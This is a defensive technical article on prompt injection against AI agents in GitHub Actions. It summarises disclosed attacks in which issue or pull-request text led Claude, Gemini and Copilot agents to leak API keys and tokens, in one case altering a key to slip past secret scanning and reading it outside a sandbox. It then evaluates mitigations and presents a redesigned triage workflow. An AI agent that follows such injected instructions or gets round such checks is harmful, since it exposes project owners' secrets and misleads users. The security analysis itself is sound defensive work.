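| The first three defences, for trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Setting `persist-credentials: false`, so that the token isn't saved, is the only improvement without a tradeoff. The researchers recommend it for every repository, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect the provider's API key or stop a contributor from persuading the reviewer not to report a flaw.

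Removing Markdown files blocks more attacks than any other single technical change, but it also hides real documentation from the reviewer. The protection may not last, because Gemini can load commands from another type of file and Claude's action accepts tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test these, but a Markdown filter would miss them.

Restricting the agent to giving advice didn't stop any of the attacks. It prevents an automatic merge, but a human reviewer may still rely on an agent's review that leaves out the flaw.

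Two attacks still worked against the first three defences combined. One was a persuasive note in the pull request's description asking for approval. The other kept the agent busy to run up the owner's bill. It cost the owner about $1.11 per pull request when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused, so a stranger would need to open a great many pull requests to cause serious expense.

Accepting only trusted authors stopped everything in this set, but only by denying outsiders the service, which would defeat the purpose of public triage. The costs in the table are also rough, because they are based on only five review tasks.

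### Three disclosures and the vendors' fixes

Security researchers had already shown vendors that these attacks could expose credentials. None of the three disclosures below depended on stealing a real project's secrets.

| Disclosure | Agent | Credentials exposed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd, December 2025 | Gemini CLI | Gemini API key and job token | Google fixed its workflow within four days |
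| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic API key and job token | Anthropic paid a bounty |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Gemini CLI action | Gemini API key | Google paid a bounty |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | GitHub Copilot | Job token and Copilot-related tokens | GitHub paid a bounty |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | Claude Code action | Anthropic API key | Anthropic fixed it six days after the report |

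Daelman, who works at the security company Aikido, tested PromptPwnd on a private copy of Google's Gemini CLI repository with test credentials. A malicious issue caused the triage agent to write its own keys into the issue's text. The agent could also access a Google Cloud token. Daelman says the same weakness affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but he doesn't name them.

Google's quick fix covered one workflow. Wang and colleagues later found the related problem in Google's scheduled triage example, and Google's action still had no default check on who could start it. After their report, Google added the subject to its security guidance.

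Aonan Guan discovered Comment and Control with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The name is a play on "command and control", the channel an intruder uses to direct a hacked machine. In a post quoted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan explains that GitHub itself serves as this channel. According to VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, Claude took instructions from a pull request's title and leaked keys in a comment, while Copilot read a hidden comment in an issue and leaked tokens in a commit. A firewall that allows connections to GitHub wouldn't have stopped either attack.

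Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that Anthropic rated the Claude finding 9.4 out of 10 for severity. But the three companies published no advisories and assigned no CVE numbers, according to VibecodedThis in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. So maintainers who had pinned an old version would have had no standard warning to update.

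When strangers can start the action, it runs shell commands in a sandbox and removes secrets from the commands' environment. Microsoft found that Claude's file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox, so Claude could use it to read the API key from the system's record of its own process. The injected text also got Claude to alter the key before printing it, and GitHub's secret scanner didn't recognise the result. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and version 2.1.128 of Claude Code blocked access to those records on 5 May. RyotaK's findings about the same action led to separate fixes.

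Microsoft began investigating because it had seen people trying prompt injections in public repositories. In a fork of a large documentation project, instructions in an issue led an agent to add malicious code to a web page and propose the change. Microsoft thinks somebody was using the fork to test the attack.

It advises maintainers never to let one workflow do all three of the following: read untrusted text, hold secrets or other sensitive access, and make changes or communicate with the outside. The single-job version of octo/widgets triage does all three. Splitting it into separate jobs helps, but the agent's job still reads untrusted text and has access to the model, so it also needs limits on where it can send data.

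Microsoft points to GitHub Agentic Workflows, which uses a read-only agent, as a stronger design, but it can still leak data. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an issue in an organization's public repository caused such an agent to reveal data from the organization's private repositories. An ordinary job token can't read other private repositories, so the agent presumably had a broader credential. Read-only access was enough for the leak because the agent could publish what it had read.

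### When a person has to start the agent

The GitInject results depend on an outsider's contribution starting the agent automatically, which doesn't happen in many projects. By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's GitHub actions reject runs triggered by outsiders. On the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, a fork's run also doesn't get the stored key that an agent may need to call its model.

The researchers changed Gemini's trigger to `pull_request_target` to get around this but left the Claude and Codex review workflows on `pull_request`. Their Claude and Codex results therefore apply best to projects that have loosened the defaults, or to attackers who can already push a branch. The newer checks in `actions/checkout` should also stop the Gemini setup from fetching a stranger's `GEMINI.md`.

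Isbarov and colleagues accept that requiring a maintainer's approval for each run would block every attack they tested, as long as the maintainer refused. Once the maintainer approves, the agent is exposed to the same text as before. GitHub's default approval setting, which the PyTorch researchers got past by fixing a typo, doesn't cover issues.

A maintainer can also unintentionally start the agent on an outsider's behalf. Suppose Maria comments on an outsider's pull request and asks Claude to review it. She has write access, so she passes the action's check. The job starts on `issue_comment`, where secrets are available and `actions/checkout` doesn't block a fork's code. If the workflow fetches the pull request, Claude may load the outsider's `CLAUDE.md` as the project's own instructions. To catch that, Maria would have to read the pull request's raw description and every changed instruction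 file before asking for the review.

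## Why proof of pipeline identity does not establish what an agent intends

When Maria asks Claude to review an outsider's pull request, Claude may follow the outsider's instructions even though every identity check passes and the job's tokens describe the job correctly. The tokens prove which workflow is running, but not what the agent will do with them, which is all "intent" means here.

Suppose one person opens an honest bug report at octo/widgets and another opens one containing a prompt injection. Each report starts the triage workflow. The two OIDC tokens name the same repository, workflow file, branch and trigger. They differ only in details of the run, such as its number, its time and the account that opened the issue, so a trust policy that accepts the first token will almost certainly accept the second.

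### What a review of the workflow file shows

If the triage job ran a script that labeled every new issue "needs-triage", a reviewer could read the script and know nearly everything it would do with the job token.

An agent's workflow file contains a task, such as choosing a label, and a list of tools. The agent picks the commands later, partly based on what strangers have written. Microsoft describes this as a move from predefined logic to a system that interprets language and decides what to do next. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) adds that shared access within a job, which is convenient for ordinary scripts, lets a misled agent do much more damage.

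### Permitted and needed operations

Let P be the set of operations a credential permits and N the set the current task needs. The excess is everything in P that isn't in N, written P \ N.

Suppose octo/widgets has 400 issues and ten labels, and the agent has to sort new issue 812 by adding one label and posting one comment. If the agent's job has `issues: write`, the main changes it can make are these:

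| Operation | Permitted (P) | Needed for issue 812 (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular label to an issue | 4,000 | 1 |
| Post a comment on an issue | 400 | 1 |
| Close an issue | 400 | 0 |
| Rewrite an issue | 400 | 0 |
| Delete an issue's comments | 400 | 0 |
| Total | 5,600 | 2 |

The excess is 5,598 operations. This count doesn't measure harm, and deleting one discussion may do more harm than adding dozens of wrong labels. It also leaves out `id-token: write`, which could add operations at any outside service that accepts the job's identity.

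Cutting the job's time limit from six hours to five minutes would shorten the token's life, but the token would still permit the same 5,598 operations the agent doesn't need. Five minutes is still plenty of time for a misled agent, which can close an issue in a second.

Narrower permissions shrink the excess only up to a point, because nobody knows exactly what N is when the team writes the workflow. The right label depends on an issue that doesn't exist yet, so P has to include every label that some future issue might need. Even if GitHub let the team permit only seven suitable labels on the new issue, six of them would usually be wrong. A rule that excluded those six would have to choose the right label, and then the team wouldn't need the agent.

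### Ordinary jobs also run code nobody has read

A sceptic could reply that identity never proved intent for ordinary jobs either. The TanStack release job had a genuine identity while it ran an attacker's code. SC Media's *Compromised GitHub Actions re-enabled, posing supply chain risks* reports that two actions from the actions-cool organization, which GitHub had disabled after an attack in May 2026, came back online on 16 September with the malicious code still in them. Workflows that called them by tag ran that code again, although nobody had edited the workflow files. In the wfx-loot campaign, the attacker did edit workflow files, and Help Net Security reports that the malicious script also forged passing status checks to get past branch protection.

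The sceptic is right about identity, but a team can do more about unreviewed code than about an agent's choices. It can pin an action to one commit, read that commit, and expect the same behaviour next week. It can also pin the agent's software, model version and prompt, but the agent's commands will still vary with the text it reads. A script that lets an issue's text change its commands has a bug that can be fixed, whereas the triage agent is supposed to let that text affect what it does.

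Strangers can also reach an agent more easily than a dependency. The tj-actions attacker needed a chain of stolen tokens to change the code in other people's jobs, whereas anyone can put text in front of a public triage agent by opening an issue. That text does not always control the agent, because newer models often refuse to follow such instructions.

The difference is one of degree, since a job that downloads and runs the latest version of a program each time also does things nobody has reviewed. But the octo/widgets team can stop running the latest version each time without losing anything important, while the triage agent has to read issues to do its job. The team therefore needs limits that apply after the agent decides what to do and before it changes anything.

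### A read-only agent whose proposals another job applies

GitHub Agentic Workflows builds such a limit into the workflow. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that GitHub moved it out of preview on 28 October and offers it on the Free, Team and Enterprise plans. Maintainers describe the task in a Markdown file, and the tool turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a run then goes roughly like this:

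1. An activation job cleans up the issue's text. It disables mentions of other users, rewrites HTML tags, removes links to unapproved sites and shortens very long text.
2. The agent starts in a container with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall limits which sites it can contact, and a separate container holds the key for the language model and forwards the agent's requests.
3. When the agent wants to change something, it records a proposal, such as adding "bug" to issue 812. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
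4. After the agent has stopped, a detection job asks a model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds any, the workflow fails.
5. Fixed checks reject operations that the maintainers haven't allowed, limit how many go through, and clean up their contents. A job with write permission applies the rest.

GitHub calls the system for recording, checking and applying proposals "safe outputs". The agent itself can't write to GitHub. The last job has a token with `issues: write`, but a fixed program controls its use. The agent can affect GitHub only through proposals that pass the checks.

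GitHub says safe outputs require one extra job. Detection adds another job and a second model run, so a label takes longer to appear and costs more. Agents that build software pose a different problem because they rely on the machine's compilers and other tools. GitHub gives the agent read-only access to most of the machine's files and hides selected folders. It acknowledges that withholding secrets from an agent makes the agent somewhat less useful. That loss matters much less for triage than for fixing bugs.

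The detection step is probably the weakest. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, with different instructions, and it may read the stranger's text. A message that fools the agent may fool the detector too. Maintainers can add ordinary security scanners, which don't follow instructions, but these will find only the patterns they are built to detect.

Keeping the model key in a separate container stops the agent from reading it, but GitHub warns against relying on that container to distinguish the agent's requests from those of other code in the agent's container. A stranger's program running there could presumably still use the model at the team's expense.

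The protections also depend on the maintainers' settings. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections don't cover write permissions granted directly or jobs that maintainers add themselves. Checks on writes also don't limit what a credential can read, and excessive read access was part of the problem in the GitLost leak.

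### Approval before a job gets its credentials

If the job that applies an agent's proposed changes names a protected environment with required reviewers, it has to wait for a person's approval before it gets any secrets or cloud access tied to that environment.

This gate is more useful after the agent's job, when the reviewer can see that the agent proposes to close issue 812 as a duplicate of issue 640 and can open both. Before the job, the reviewer sees the issue but has to guess what the agent will do. The second job must then apply exactly the proposal the reviewer saw, because if it calls the model again, the result may differ from what the reviewer approved.

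GitHub (2021) recommended environment protection rules for guarding secrets. Environments were designed for deployments, which made them awkward for other kinds of approval. In 2026 GitHub began letting jobs use an environment without automatically creating a deployment, so a team can use one to approve labels or closures without cluttering its deployment history.

Each approval requires a person's attention. If octo/widgets receives 30 issues a day and each approval takes a minute, somebody spends half an hour a day checking labels and might as well add them by hand. Reviewers who see 29 sensible proposals are also likely to check the thirtieth less carefully. The same problem affects the suspicious runs that GitHub now holds for approval in public repositories, and TechRepublic advises owners not to approve unclear cases just to clear the queue. Approval works better for rare and serious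 operations, such as a release.

Even a careful reviewer approves a whole job, not each request it makes. If the job contains an agent, the agent can change what it does after approval. A job that requires approval should therefore run only a fixed script.

### A broker that keeps the credential

A broker is a service outside the job that holds a credential the job doesn't have. The job proves its identity with an OIDC token and requests one operation, and the broker checks the request against its rules. The broker can then carry out the operation itself or return a credential valid only for that operation.

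Whether the broker can give the agent a credential or must act itself depends on the service. AWS can issue a temporary credential for uploading a single file, because the broker can attach a session policy that names the file. GitHub can narrow an installation token to one repository and one kind of permission, but not to one issue or label. For triage, the broker would have to keep the token and add the label itself.

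Products sold as brokers don't all work this way. Aembit (2026) describes an action that exchanges GitHub's OIDC token for AWS, Azure, database or API credentials and makes them available to later steps in the job. This removes stored secrets from GitHub. But if one of those steps runs an agent, the agent can do everything the credential permits, so it has the same excess permissions as before.

A broker that keeps its credentials becomes a valuable target, and the team has to run it, update its rules and handle its outages. It can confirm that a request comes from the triage job, concerns the new issue and names a permitted label, but it can't determine whether the agent chose "question" because the issue is a question or because a stranger asked for that label. Granite, the modified runner that gives each step its own permissions, has the same limitation.

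### Rules on who may start a workflow

The trigger rules that GitHub previewed in June can limit who can start an agent. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, GitHub checks the administrators' allow list before a run begins. Actor rules, which cover people and bots, can also specify repository roles.

By default, anyone who can write to a repository can also start its workflows. The new rules separate these permissions, so octo/widgets could let a contributor push code without letting them run the release workflow. The rules aren't in the workflow file, so editing that file can't remove them. GitHub's November documentation implies that the rules have since become generally available. Administrators can first run a rule in evaluate mode, which records what it would block without blocking it.

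A rule that admits only team members doesn't suit a public triage agent. However, Agentic Workflows rejects pull requests from forks by default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. It identifies forks by repository ID, so renaming a repository doesn't bypass the check.

Trigger rules also don't cover the case where a trusted person starts a job that reads a stranger's text, as Maria did. GitHub said in March that it would add controls based on the role of the text's author. The June preview of Agentic Workflows included an "integrity filter" on the GitHub content an agent can see. This may be the same idea, but GitHub (2026) gives no details. Such a filter could hide outsiders' comments from an agent that fixes bugs for the team, but an agent that labels new issues still has to read the ones outsiders write.

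### Secrets tied to one workflow

GitHub's March 2026 plan includes "scoped secrets", which only a chosen workflow, branch or environment can use. GitHub also said it would stop people with ordinary write access from managing secrets.

GitHub aimed to release a public preview of scoped secrets within three to six months, or by September at the latest. Its summary of released features that summer didn't include them, and GitHub doesn't appear to have announced them by the end of November. Until it does, a team can get part of the effect by storing each secret in an environment and limiting which branches may use it. GitLab has moved faster, announcing that its Secrets Manager, which can limit a secret to one job, would become generally available in October (GitLab, 2026).

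The drawback of scoping secrets to workflows is mostly administrative, since renaming a workflow file could leave it without its secrets. The larger limitation is that scoping is another identity check. It would not stop a misled agent in the unaltered triage workflow from misusing the secret, because the secret is meant for that workflow.

Microsoft's advice to use a separate key for each workflow and environment helps more here. If the triage agent has its own model key, the team can limit its spending and look for calls that triage would not normally make. It can also revoke that key without stopping anything else.

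### Putting the agent, the requester or the task in the token

If a token doesn't contain enough information, an obvious remedy is to add more claims. GitHub's OIDC tokens can already carry some of it:

| Information | What a team can use now | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | `job_workflow_ref`, if only the agent's job uses that workflow file | Which program in the job asked for the token |
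| The requester | `actor` | Who wrote the text the agent reads |
| The task | `event_name`, which gives the trigger | The particular issue and the operations it needs |

A cloud service could use the first row to refuse every token from the agent's workflow file. According to Cloud Posse (2026), GitHub added custom properties to OIDC tokens in April 2026. These help less because they describe the repository, so a property such as `team: payments` is the same for the release script and the triage agent.

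OAuth, the family of standards that lets a program act for somebody else, has fields that can describe more than a pipeline's identity. The `act` claim, added in 2020, can name the program acting on a person's behalf. The `authorization_details` field, added by a 2023 extension, can describe a permitted operation precisely, such as a payment of a certain amount to a certain account. GitHub could in principle sign a similar statement that a job may label issue 812 and do nothing else.

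This would bring P much closer to N only if the platform set the task before the agent read anything from a stranger, and if every service that received the token could interpret the task and refuse other requests. A task that the agent could write itself would prove only what the agent had asked for. Even with both conditions met, the signature would show only what somebody had asked the agent to do, and the agent might still do the permitted task badly or for the wrong reason.

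### The octo/widgets triage workflow, redesigned

For triage, the team can get most of the benefit now with Agentic Workflows. The settings at the top of its Markdown file could look like this:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
timeout-minutes: 5
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, feature, enhancement, documentation, question, help-wanted, good-first-issue]
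    max: 1
  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

The tool checks the role of whoever triggers a run, so the team has to open that check to everybody. It gives the agent no shell and no `id-token: write`, and it stores a model key that no other workflow uses, with a low spending limit. The key stays in the separate container. (If the team chose GitHub's Copilot as its agent, it might not need a stored key, since Copilot's command-line program can now run in Actions with the job token.)

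The team also wants help with duplicate issues. Closing an issue is more serious than labelling it, so the agent may only propose closing a duplicate, and the team's own job waits for a maintainer's approval. Safe outputs doesn't protect that job, so the job's script has to check the proposal itself.

| Job | Access to GitHub | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read code and issues | Nothing |
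| Detection | No write access | Nothing, but it can stop the run |
| Apply the label and comment | `issues: write` | One of seven labels and one comment on the new issue |
| Close a duplicate | `issues: write`, after approval | Whether the new issue is open |

Both jobs that write take the issue number from GitHub's record of the event, not from the agent. The release workflow keeps its own environment and trust policy, and an actor rule allows only maintainers to start workflows by hand.

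The team should also keep the issue trigger, since a nightly schedule would let the agent's job write to the default branch's cache. If the team needs a schedule, it can block those writes with `cache-mode`, which GitHub released around September and which can be set for a whole workflow or a single job.

The agent can now bring about eight operations on issue 812 without anyone's approval, one for each of the seven labels and one for the comment. It needs two of them, so the excess falls from 5,598 operations to six, all of them wrong labels. The comment is the larger risk, because the checks can limit the number of comments, their length and their links, but not whether they are true. A stranger might still get the agent to assure users, under the project's name, that a dangerous version of the library is safe to install.
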